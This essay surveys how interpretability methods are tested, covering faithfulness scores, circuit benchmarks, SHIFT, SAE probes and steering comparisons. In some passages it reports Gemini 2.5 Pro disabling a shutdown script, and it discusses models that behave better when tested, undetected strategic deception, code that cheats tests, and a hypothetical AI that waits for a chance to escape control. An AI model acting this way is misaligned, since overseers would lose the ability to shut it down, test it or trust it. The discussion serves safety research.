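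Nobody knows the true circuits in the four pretrained models, so MIB scores the proposed ones by their faithfulness. Let m be how strongly the output favours the right answer over the answer to a second, altered input. Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as

f = ( m(circuit) − m(nothing) ) / ( m(full model) − m(nothing) )

To get m(circuit), they run the model on the original input but replace every value outside the circuit with its value on the altered input. For m(nothing), they take every value from the altered input. If m is 5 for the full model, −1 for nothing and 3.8 for the circuit, then f = 4.8/6 = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of the behaviour.

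Larger circuits usually preserve more of the behaviour, so Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. They summarise the resulting curve in two ways. The area under the curve is useful for finding parts that help with the task. The gap between the curve and 1 is a better measure of how closely the circuits match everything the model does, including its mistakes. A gap of 0 is a perfect match.

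For indirect object identification, MIB has both kinds of score, although on different networks:

| Method | Known network: how well it ranks true connections (1 is best) | GPT-2 Small: gap from full faithfulness (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP with integrated gradients (over inputs) | 0.71 | 0.03 |
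| EAP with integrated gradients (over activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| A learned mask over connections | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Exact patching directly measures the effects that the EAP methods estimate. It had the best faithfulness on GPT-2 but did worse than random scores on the known network. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is so slow. They add that testing connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many are removed together. Information flow routes, which involves no interventions, did as well as one version of EAP on the known network but had far worse faithfulness on GPT-2.

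These differences could come from the networks rather than the scores, and one network with a known mechanism is too few to rank methods reliably. Still, the table gives no reason to assume that the method with the most faithful circuits is also the best at finding the true circuits. EAP with integrated gradients over inputs had the best average faithfulness across all the tasks and pretrained models.

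MIB's other track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable. Suppose researchers think a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one, and that they have found where it stores the carry. They run the model on 17 + 25, but replace the values at that location with those from a run on 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If they are right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps for which the model's output matches the algorithm's output.

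No method did well at finding the carry. On Llama, the best average over layers was 54%, and the results on Google's Gemma 2 were no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues note that these models may not contain a carry variable. A low score on a known network would mean that the method had failed, but on a pretrained model it could also mean that researchers had guessed the wrong algorithm.

The methods did better with multiple-choice questions, where the proposed algorithm first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. On Gemma, a method trained with the algorithm as a guide located the position variable with an average score of 77%. Selecting from the model's unprocessed dimensions scored 63%, and selecting from SAE features scored 51%. Across the benchmark, SAE features were generally no better than the unprocessed dimensions. This counts against using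 SAEs to locate variables that researchers have already specified. It is weaker evidence about whether SAEs can find concepts that nobody has thought to look for.

Researchers later competed on the same benchmark, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods using nonlinear functions located variables substantially better. This may be because models store some variables in ways that linear methods miss. But a more flexible method is also easier to fit to whatever algorithm researchers propose, and the score alone can't show which explanation is right.

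### More than one circuit

Scoring a method against a single true circuit assumes that there is only one to find. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this on a task in which a model repeats part of an earlier sequence. They ran ACDC on five models from the Pythia family, using common words in some runs and rare words in others, and obtained 75 circuits. (More precisely, they used tokens, the words and fragments of words that language models process.)

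Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded that ACDC was picking from many interchangeable circuits that do the same computation. The circuits for common and rare words differed in structure, but so did circuits from repeated runs with equally common words. Connections that ACDC found only with one kind of word also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared across most conditions alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

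One study used networks whose mechanisms were partly known to check that its tests could detect a real difference. Small transformers were trained to copy from the input when given one cue and to recall memorised pairs when given another. In six of these networks, direct intervention confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts. The tests detected the difference in all six, so they probably would have detected a large difference in the Pythia models.

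Penalizing a method for missing one particular connection makes little sense if an ordinary model has many equally good circuits. This penalty is more reasonable on InterpBench, because strict training should remove most alternative routes. But that training also makes InterpBench's networks less like ordinary models, which often have backup routes.

Circuits in ordinary models may also not be specific to their tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five pretrained models. They used EAP with integrated gradients to find circuits of attention heads and MLP layers. On average, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. The circuits overlapped heavily because they shared most of their MLP layers. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific, but the neurons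 varied greatly from one example of a task to the next. Researchers can't detect a lack of specificity with InterpBench, because each of its networks does only one task, or with a faithfulness score for a single task.

### When faithfulness favours the worse circuit

Researchers use faithfulness both to guide the search for circuits and to judge the results. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether faithfulness can be used to reliably identify the better of two circuits of the same size. They used four tasks for which researchers had already described circuits in pretrained language models, and ten networks from InterpBench.

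They first measured each circuit's faithfulness by comparing its output probabilities with the full model's on 100 prompts. Then, on 100 different prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model or, for a task about completing a range of years, how often it gave a valid answer. They called it misranking when the circuit that scored as more faithful did worse on the second measure.

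On the pretrained models, faithfulness misranked 13.2% of pairs of circuits from edgewise subnetwork probing, 15.9% from EAP, 20.6% from ACDC and 24.4% from EAP with integrated gradients. On InterpBench's networks, the rates for the same methods ranged from 2.5% to 16.2%. These tests followed the usual procedure of taking the values outside each circuit from other prompts.

Most of these mistakes were probably small. On the pretrained models, when choosing by faithfulness gave the worse circuit, that circuit agreed with the full model about one to two percentage points less often than the better one, on average. With only 100 test prompts, one percentage point is a single prompt. The two measures also differ slightly, because a circuit can have more accurate probabilities overall and still get more of the top answers wrong. The results are therefore a reason not to choose between similar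 circuits based on a small difference in faithfulness, more than evidence that the score is useless.

The mistakes were much larger when Geng and colleagues set the values outside the circuit to zero. They made altered versions of the published circuit for the year task by replacing some of its connections with others, and compared these versions with one another. The worse version was rated more faithful in 53.4% of pairs, and in those pairs it did worse by an average of 25.5 percentage points. On one InterpBench network, they compared altered versions with the known circuit itself. The worse of the two was rated more faithful in 71.7% of comparisons, and in those it did worse by an average of 61 percentage points. Zeroing may have removed constants that the known circuit needed.

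Geng and colleagues think misranking happens because replacing values outside a circuit disturbs the parts inside it, which still receive some of those values as input. One circuit may perform better than another because the disturbance affects it less, even if it is no better an account of how the model works. To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that were misranked on both sets of prompts and differed in performance by at least half a percentage point. They then restored some of the values that the full model would have produced, without changing the circuits.

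This reversed the preference in 96 of the 100 cases. A case counted as a success if any of up to 50 different restorations worked on both sets of prompts, and some restorations included most of the available groups of connections. But in 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough. The experiment is strong evidence that the replaced values contributed to the selected mistakes. It doesn't provide a better score, because the restored values may give a circuit information it couldn't have computed itself, as Geng and colleagues point out.

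Geng and colleagues judge which circuit is better by how often it agrees with the full model, but measuring this also requires intervention. They replace everything outside the circuit, always with values from other prompts. The measure could therefore be distorted in the same way as faithfulness, and a circuit could match the model's answers by a different mechanism. They accept that they have shown a failure to rank circuits by behaviour, not by mechanism. On InterpBench, someone could test mechanism more directly by checking whether circuits with higher faithfulness also contain more of the known connections.

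## What makes a practical test a fair one?

A faithful circuit is useful to someone who wants a more honest chatbot only if it helps make the chatbot honest. In 2025, Marks set two conditions for testing a method on a downstream task. The goal must not refer to interpretability, and the method must beat other methods in a fair comparison. The second condition depends on the first, because if the goal were to find a circuit, for example, there would be no other methods to compare it with.

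The first condition applies to the goal and not to the tools, which makes some cases less obvious. Suppose researchers train a model to pursue a hidden goal, and colleagues who don't know the goal try to discover it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in December 2025, treats this game as a test of whether people can understand what is happening inside a model. The game still meets Marks's condition because "Work out what this model is trying to do" doesn't mention features or circuits, and a team could win by questioning the model cleverly.

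Or suppose researchers think a single direction in a model's activations controls whether the model refuses harmful requests. They remove the direction, and the model starts to comply. Making the model comply can count as a downstream task, because people who write adversarial prompts have the same goal, and their prompts can serve as the baseline. Showing only that removing the direction switches off some features labelled "refusal" wouldn't count.

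The team at Google DeepMind makes a similar distinction but asks for less than Marks does. When a project's main contribution is an explanation, they are satisfied if it leads to a correct prediction that is neither trivial nor purely about interpretability concepts. When the main contribution is a new method, they consider baselines crucial. A correct prediction is evidence that an insight is real, but showing that interpretability was needed to get the result requires a baseline.

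### Equal resources

Marks gives the example of a method that uses a model's internals and some data about honesty to make the model more honest. Researchers should compare it with telling the model to be honest, putting the same data in the prompt as examples, and fine-tuning the model on the data. If these alternatives didn't have access to the data, a better result from the interpretability method might show only that the data was useful.

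Benchmarks that compare methods for investigating models have the same difficulty. *Pando*, a benchmark from 2026, criticises an earlier one, AuditBench, for a "free-for-all" approach. AuditBench gave a large budget to an automated tool that questions models, but for SAEs it gave the investigator results on only 50 fixed prompts. Pando gives every method the same inputs and responses, and also gives the interpretability methods information from the model's internals. This prevents a method from winning because it happened to ask better questions, but it also removes any advantage a method might have in deciding what to ask. AuditBench's looser comparison may therefore be a better guide for someone choosing a tool.

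Researchers also have to decide whether some methods count as interpretability or as baselines. Marks counts a method as interpretability only if it relies on people understanding the model's internal computation. Marks treats a linear probe that just raises an alarm as a baseline, because nobody has to understand what it detects. A researcher who counted the same probe as interpretability could credit its success to the field.

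### From toy demonstrations to real use

Marks divides practical demonstrations into three grades. In a fair fight, every method follows the task's rules about what it may use. In a no-holds-barred fight, the rivals may do anything a sensible engineer would, including collecting data that a fair fight would withhold. A demonstration in the wild deals with a problem that came up in real use and that nobody designed as a test.

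Marks asks interpretability researchers only for fair fights, which can be on toy tasks, and thinks these fights provide most of the evidence that an insight is real. The more demanding grades also depend on whether the problem is likely to occur naturally, which Marks thinks researchers can partly judge by reasoning about the problems that future AI systems will cause.

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2023 series of essays that interpretability methods shouldn't be held to an easier standard than other tools. In 2024, he set out five levels of rigour. The lowest two are asserting an explanation without testing it, and confirming a simple prediction. The third is a toy demonstration, in which a method does a useful kind of task under simplified or hand-picked conditions. The fourth is useful engineering, which requires a tool to do something useful better than other machine-learning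 techniques can. The highest is net safety benefit, which requires a tool to help reduce the risks from AI more than it helps people build more capable systems.

Useful engineering is close to Marks's no-holds-barred grade, but Marks has no equivalent of Casper's highest level, net safety benefit. A tool could succeed in real use by making a commercial model more capable and still not reach that level. Casper also thought that very little research had gone beyond toy demonstrations. The best case was a study in which researchers extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to skilled players, and Casper thought even that only just counted as useful engineering.

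### A classifier that learned gender instead of profession

Marks's own example of a fair fight shows how hard it is to choose the right baseline. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

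The classifier could fit the training labels perfectly by learning either profession or gender, so the labels can't be used to tell which one it should learn. The usual remedies need labelled examples that break the correlation between the two, such as biographies of male nurses, but the task didn't allow them.

Marks and colleagues called their solution SHIFT, short for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. They built the classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and used SAEs to break these activations down into features. Then they estimated how much each feature a contributed to the classifier's decision on a biography x:

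effect of a = m(x, with a set to 0) − m(x)

Here m is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. If removing a feature lowers p from 0.9 to 0.6, m rises from about 0.11 to 0.51, so the effect is about 0.4. A large positive effect means the classifier was relying on the feature. The effects were estimated from gradients to avoid testing every feature separately.

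This left 67 features. The researchers inspected each one by reading the passages on which it was most active and checking which words became more or less likely when they removed it. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted words associated with women, and set all 55 to zero. As an optional last step, they trained the classifier a little further on the original biased data.

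The table gives the results on the balanced set as percentages. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50%.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
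| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Removing 55 neurons chosen using balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Removing 55 features chosen using balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The original classifier had mostly learned gender. Its two overall accuracies imply that it was right about 99% of the time for male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% of the time for everyone else. SHIFT with further training did about as well overall as a classifier trained on balanced data, which contained the information that SHIFT was not allowed to use under the rules.

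SAE features were clearly better than neurons for this purpose. Marks and colleagues tried the same thing with neurons but gave up because they couldn't interpret them. Even when they broke the rules and used balanced data to find the 55 neurons that mattered most for gender, removing those neurons did worse than SHIFT.

The main competing method was the concept bottleneck, which measures how closely the model's activations match each of a list of concepts, then trains a classifier that can use only those measurements. According to Marks, it was the only reasonable baseline the researchers could think of that followed the rules. But Marks has also called it "arguably another interp technique", in which case SHIFT hadn't beaten a strong method from outside interpretability.

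### Deleting the gendered words

Tim Hua later found such a rival, a very simple method that removes gendered words, such as "he" and "she", from the biographies and trains an ordinary classifier on what is left. In *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, Hua argued that the task was too easy to be a meaningful test of SHIFT.

Hua tried this with a classifier that used only a language model's embeddings, the numbers that represent each word before any of the model's layers process it. The classifier averaged these over the biography, so it had no information about word order. It reached 92.7% accuracy on balanced data, compared with 89% for a classifier trained on balanced data from the start. These figures aren't directly comparable with SHIFT's 93.1%, because they come from a single run on a different model and the approach worked less well with Pythia's embeddings.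 But they show that the task requires very little of a language model's computation.

Marks accepted that word deletion was competitive with SHIFT. Word deletion obviously wouldn't work for cues that don't depend on particular words, but Marks pointed out that SHIFT might not work for them either. Saliency maps had turned out to resemble edge detection, and SHIFT might similarly be "fancy token deletion". Ruling that out would require a task on which SHIFT succeeds and deleting words fails.

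The comparison left out word deletion, which the rules allowed. Marks and colleagues had ruled out certain labelled data, which excluded the standard methods for removing unwanted cues, but they hadn't ruled out editing the text. Marks concludes that a method has to beat the best baseline that exists, even if its inventors don't know about it. Nobody can be certain they have found that baseline, so a win in a fair test is provisional, especially before people with no stake in the method have tried to match it.

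SHIFT may still have an advantage when nobody knows what the unwanted cue is. To delete gendered words, people must already suspect that gender is the problem, whereas someone inspecting features might discover it. Marks isn't sure that interpretability is useful for discovering such cues, and thinks SHIFT matters more as a way to remove a known cue when no labelled data isolates it. Hua's finding made Marks less confident that SHIFT would work on harder tasks, but no less convinced that interpretability suits this kind of problem.

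Another critic questioned whether SHIFT had avoided using the forbidden information. To interpret the features, the researchers read passages from the Pile, a large collection of general text. These passages presumably included people who didn't fit the training pattern, so they might have helped the researchers separate gender from profession even though they weren't labelled biographies. One of SHIFT's creators replied that the researchers could probably have interpreted the features about as well from the biased biographies alone. Repeating the inspection with only those biographies would test this.

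By then the task had become a standard way to compare SAEs. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) and *SAEBench* (2025) automated SHIFT, so that people no longer had to judge each feature, and turned the result into a score:

score = (accuracy after removing features − biased accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − biased accuracy)

With the figures for SHIFT before further training, this would be (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. The goal of removing gender bias doesn't refer to interpretability, so it meets Marks's first condition. But the formula doesn't include what deleting words would achieve, so it can rank one SAE above another without showing that either is worth using. An SAE whose features only detected particular words might score well. SAEBench also uses Amazon reviews, which makes its results depend less on the biographies. *Scalable Circuit Learning for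 Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still used the biographies and treated SHIFT as a method to match.

### Measuring progress towards a distant goal

AI safety researchers often want methods that will work on future models, but they can't test methods on those models yet. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind starts with a distant goal, which it calls a North Star, and then looks for a proxy task that should indicate progress towards it. Nanda also presented the team's approach in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

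Some models behave better when they recognise that they are being tested, so the tests don't reveal how they would behave otherwise. The North Star, or long-term goal, is to stop future models from acting differently when tested. The proxy task is to suppress this behaviour in a current model. Researchers must still check that the model changed because it no longer thought it was being tested, and not because the intervention had some other effect.

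Google DeepMind's team judges a proxy by asking whether success on it would make them believe they had made progress towards the North Star. They now think much of their research on SAEs in 2024 failed this test. They had measured how accurately an SAE could reconstruct a model's activations with a given number of active features. A perfect reconstruction would have been impressive, but they didn't know what a slightly smaller error meant, or how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful.

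Another of the team's examples is close to SHIFT. The North Star is to control what a model learns when researchers can't remove a misleading cue from its training data. In the proxy task, every training example contains such a cue, and researchers must stop the model from learning it without changing the data. That restriction would exclude Hua's solution. Because the North Star concerns cues that can't be removed, the restriction would be arbitrary for gendered words, which anyone can delete, but more reasonable for cues such as subtle hints that a capable model is in training, which may be impossible to remove completely.

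### When the score goes up and the goal gets no closer

A proxy tends to become less reliable when researchers try too hard to improve their score on it, which is an instance of Goodhart's law. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now" in its reasoning.

Suppose the benchmark consists mostly of lies that come with admissions like this, and the developers repeatedly adjust the detector, keeping each change that raises its score. The easiest way to raise the score is to get better at spotting admissions, so the detector may end up with a nearly perfect score while missing a model that deceives people strategically and never writes down that it is doing so. This can happen without anyone cheating. The score is still accurate for the benchmark, but it is no longer a good measure of how well the detector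 catches lies.

The team advises researchers to look regularly for ways success on the proxy could differ from success on the real goal. Researchers should ask what they would miss by relying on the score alone and try the method on different kinds of data. If the proxy no longer tracks the real goal, they should change it or choose another. When no proxy is good enough, the team usually prefers to wait for more capable models. For instance, the team considers it reasonable to postpone research on lie detection until there are better examples of models deceiving people without being set up to do so.

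These safeguards depend heavily on judgement, since nobody can check a proxy against a model that doesn't exist. Keeping some measurements out of the optimisation can help. Jack Lindsey gave Google DeepMind's team an example from his team's work at Anthropic, which used steering vectors to make a model less aware that it was in a test. Lindsey's team wanted to know how often the model would misbehave if it believed the situation was real. Choosing the vector that produced the most misbehaviour might have caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it, so they needed to choose a vector by how well it suppressed the model's awareness of the test, and only then measure the misbehaviour.

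Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking an insight at the end of a project but not especially helpful for guiding the research. Google DeepMind's team partly agrees. It lets researchers explore without a proxy task for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, but then expects them to find a task that confirms their insight or move on.

### Trying the easy methods first

Google DeepMind's team recommends that once researchers have a task, they start with the simplest methods that might work and try more complicated ones only if these fail. The simple methods include prompting, steering, probing, reading the model's written reasoning, and writing the beginning of its answer for it. The team admits that interpretability researchers, including themselves, are biased towards intellectually exciting techniques.

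The team followed its own advice when investigating why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. While solving a series of maths problems, the model learned that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Methods that analyse internals take a lot of resources to use on such a large model, so the team first read the model's reasoning. Its reasoning seemed confused because the model couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the team added to the prompt that the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

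This result fits their explanation well, but a model with some tendency to protect itself might also obey such an emphatic instruction. A more elaborate method would have had to rule out the same possibility. The team no longer thinks analysing a model's internals is inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour, because both can mislead.

The team wants researchers to develop new methods, even complicated ones, once the standard methods have failed on a well-chosen task and the researchers understand why. What counts as simple also depends on which tools a team already has. But the order of work matters for fairness, because researchers who spend months building a method before looking for baselines have a reason not to look very hard. If someone had tried the easiest ways to remove gender from the biographies before developing SHIFT, they might well have thought of deleting the gendered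 words.

### Which problems suit interpretability?

Marks thinks interpretability researchers often choose tasks on which they should expect to lose to ordinary machine learning, which is very good at changing any behaviour that people can recognise. Developers collect inputs, judge the model's responses and train it to produce better ones. If a model flatters its users, for example, developers can see this in its answers and train it to stop. A steering vector made from examples of flattery uses much the same information, and Marks doubts that it will beat the best ordinary methods.

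Marks therefore recommends problems that people can't readily detect from a model's behaviour. People may miss a problem because they don't know enough to judge what they see. Suppose a model writes code that passes its tests by cheating, in a way too subtle for reviewers to notice. If the model represents internally that it is cheating but doesn't disclose this, a method that could extract the information would help reviewers who couldn't find the cheating by reading the code.

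Such tasks still need strong baselines. Many researchers have built classifiers to tell whether a model believes a statement, but in every case Marks knew of, asking the model with a well-written prompt would have been a strong baseline. Scoring is also difficult. When a method makes a model reveal a secret, the confession may be false, and there may be no independent way to check it. By contrast, it's usually easy to see when someone has tricked a model into giving forbidden instructions.

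The other reason is that the right data may be unavailable. Marks describes a pneumonia classifier trained on x-rays where all the sick patients come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another. The classifier may learn to tell the hospitals apart, and fixing the data could involve moving sick patients between them. A more speculative case is an AI system that behaves well until it's certain that it has a real chance to escape human control. If testers can't convincingly imitate that chance, the system will behave exactly like a trustworthy one in every test, though its internal computation might still differ.

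Researchers who follow this advice have to make their test problems partly artificial, because they couldn't use behaviour to check whether a method had fixed a fault if nobody could detect the fault from behaviour. They therefore create a fault themselves and withhold the information that reveals it. Marks and colleagues, for example, had biographies of male nurses but used them only for scoring and for comparisons that deliberately broke the rules.

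One researcher objected to Marks that in practice someone would just collect the missing data, and doubted that the problem would often arise if people put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability. Marks agrees that, outside research, people should usually try to get better data first. The objection is strong for professors and nurses, weaker for the two hospitals, and weaker still for an AI system waiting for an opportunity that testers can't fake.

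## How have interpretability methods done on practical tasks?

By early 2025, interpretability researchers had put a lot of effort into SAEs but had little evidence that SAEs helped with anything outside interpretability. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, looked for a practical task on which SAEs could at least compete with simpler tools. They reasoned that if SAEs could ever help with a task as hard as catching a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, SAEs should already let people do something new.

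### Detecting harmful requests

The task was to detect when someone asks a chatbot for help with something harmful, even if the request differs from those in the detector's training data. Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar requests. A linear probe can use every dimension of a model's activations, so it may learn accidental patterns in its training data. A probe that can use only a few SAE features has less opportunity to do this. If those features correspond to ideas such as danger or violence, the probe should still work when the wording changes.

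The training data combined harmful requests from one public collection with ordinary instructions from another. The researchers added jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's refusals) to some of the harmful requests. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. For the unfamiliar data, they used different collections, jailbreaks and ways of making prompts innocent, such as asking the model to repeat the text in capitals. They had 4,046 training examples and 3,850 unfamiliar ones. They took the activations from one layer of a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion weights.

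The team scored each probe by the area under the curve, as InterpBench does, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and about 0.999 on unfamiliar data. No single SAE feature fit even the training data. Probes that combined about 20 features did almost perfectly on new examples of the familiar kind but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

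The SAEs had been trained on general text instead of conversations, so the team trained them further on chats, which closed only about half the gap. The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. On familiar data, these probes scored less than 0.003 lower than probes trained on the original activations, but on unfamiliar data they scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower. The SAEs were therefore losing some information that mattered mainly when the requests changed.

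Smith and colleagues couldn't tell why the SAE probes had failed. The SAEs may have missed concepts the model uses. Or "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE wouldn't have helped much.

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team checked the data and found that only the harmless collection contained questions. It removed this difference and several others before the main comparison. This probably helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned to detect question marks.

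After this project, the team cut back its research on improving SAEs. Smith and colleagues say the probing results alone wouldn't have been enough to justify this decision. But other groups had found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods at removing dangerous knowledge from models and at steering them, and most of the successes were on narrow tasks, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for patterns in text). The team still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, but no longer expected them to transform the field and suspected that the field had invested too much in them.

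### Gains that disappeared

A single task might happen to suit linear probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used 113 datasets. The task in each is to answer a yes-or-no question about a piece of text, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether a named athlete plays basketball or whether a sentence is grammatical.

To build an SAE probe, they found the features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, kept the top 16 or 128, and trained a simple classifier on them. They used five standard methods as baselines, including an ordinary linear probe. They then simulated someone who tries every available method, picks the one that does best on validation data, and uses it on fresh test data. If SAE probes are useful, adding them to the options should improve the test results. This procedure guards against the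 common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting whichever happens to do best on the test data.

With plenty of clean, balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues hadn't expected much here, because a linear probe with enough data needs little help. They therefore tried four harder conditions:

- Scarce data, with as few as two training examples.
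- Unbalanced data, in which one class made up as little as 5% of the examples.
- Wrong labels, with up to half of them flipped at random.
- Shifted data, in which the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language.

SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement on average in any of them. (For wrong labels and shifted data, where validation results are a poor guide, the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with a linear probe.)

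One of the shifted tasks shows how a feature's label can mislead. The probe had to detect the phrase "living room". A feature labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations. When the researchers tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature was most active in English and inactive in French. This suggests that it was closer to a detector for the English phrase than for the concept of a living room.

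SAE probes seemed more promising when they used activations from the whole text. An earlier Anthropic study, which found a slight advantage for SAE probes, had used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token's activations. When they copied the Anthropic approach on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

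But the SAE probes now had information from the whole prompt, while the baselines still had only the last token. The researchers therefore built a baseline that learns which parts of the prompt matter:

score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ · v), where the weights aₜ = softmax(xₜ · q)

Here xₜ is the list of activations at position t. The learned direction q determines how much weight each position gets, and the weights add up to 1. The learned direction v measures the property. With this baseline included, the share fell to 8.7%.

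The researchers also used features to find faults in datasets. A feature that responds to ungrammatical text disagreed with many labels in CoLA, a collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not, and the feature was often right. When the researchers had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. In another dataset, the researchers used an SAE feature for punctuation to discover that ChatGPT's text was more likely to end with a full stop and human text with a space. In both cases, they later found that an ordinary linear probe could have led them to the same fault.

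*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the team was "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs", and that the improvements disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong baseline. One advantage remained on sentences mislabelled in CoLA, where a single SAE feature was considerably more accurate than a linear probe trained on the faulty labels, probably because the probe had more freedom and had learned some of the mistakes.

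This is stronger evidence than the harmful-request experiment because of the number of datasets. However, Kantamneni and colleagues ran their main experiments on the layer where the baselines did best, which may not have been the best layer for SAEs. They also acknowledge that probing is a proxy, and that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might improve a probe only slightly.

### Steering against prompting

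*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on detecting concepts in what a model reads and on changing what it writes. It used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models, drawn from the labels of existing SAE features. A language model wrote passages that included each concept, and the methods that learn from labelled data got 144 examples per concept.

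In the steering test, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while bringing in the concept. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f), or 0 if any of the three is 0

An answer with scores of 1, 2 and 2 gets 1.5 overall. A fluent, helpful answer that never mentions the concept gets 0, and so does an answer that is only about the bridge, if the judge decides it ignored the instruction. For each steering method, the researchers tried 14 strengths on half of the instructions and tested the best one on the other half.

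| Method | Detecting the concept (1 is best) | Steering (2 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
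| SAE feature chosen with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Prompting was clearly the best way to steer, and SAEs were far behind. Linear probes were among the best detectors but did even worse than SAEs at steering, so a direction that detects a concept well may still steer poorly. Similarly, choosing each SAE feature with labelled data instead of by its label made detection much better but steering slightly worse. Poor labels therefore caused much of the SAEs' trouble with detection.

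The detection scores also call for some caution, because a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. The task required little of the model's internal computation, as with the gendered words that SHIFT removed.

Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, came fairly close to prompting on the smaller model. On the larger model, prompting improved greatly and ReFT-r1 didn't, which suggests that prompting gets harder to beat as models become more capable. But AxBench tests how well each method gets a model to bring up a topic, which prompts are good at. Users can get round prompts, which is one reason to want other ways to control models, but the main comparison doesn't test how well each method would hold up against someone trying to undo it.

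Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer a partial rebuttal. They used a new supervised procedure to select and label SAE features, and report that SAEs then came close to LoRA on the same benchmark. This large improvement suggests that the original comparison underestimated what SAE features can do. But LoRA itself scored well below prompting in the original results, and a procedure that needs labelled examples of a concept gives up part of the appeal of SAEs, which is that they learn without labels.

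### Were the tasks badly chosen?

In a comment on Google DeepMind's post about the harmful-request experiment, Marks argued that the result was weaker evidence about SAEs than the team thought, because even an SAE that broke activations down perfectly might not produce probes that generalise better. Marks thought the team had instead tested whether classifiers do better on unfamiliar data when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and that there had never been a very strong reason to expect this. A fairer test would let people read the features and decide which ones the probe may use, as SHIFT does. More generally, Marks was disappointed by researchers' "bad judgement" in choosing tasks where interpretability had little realistic chance of being more useful than other methods.

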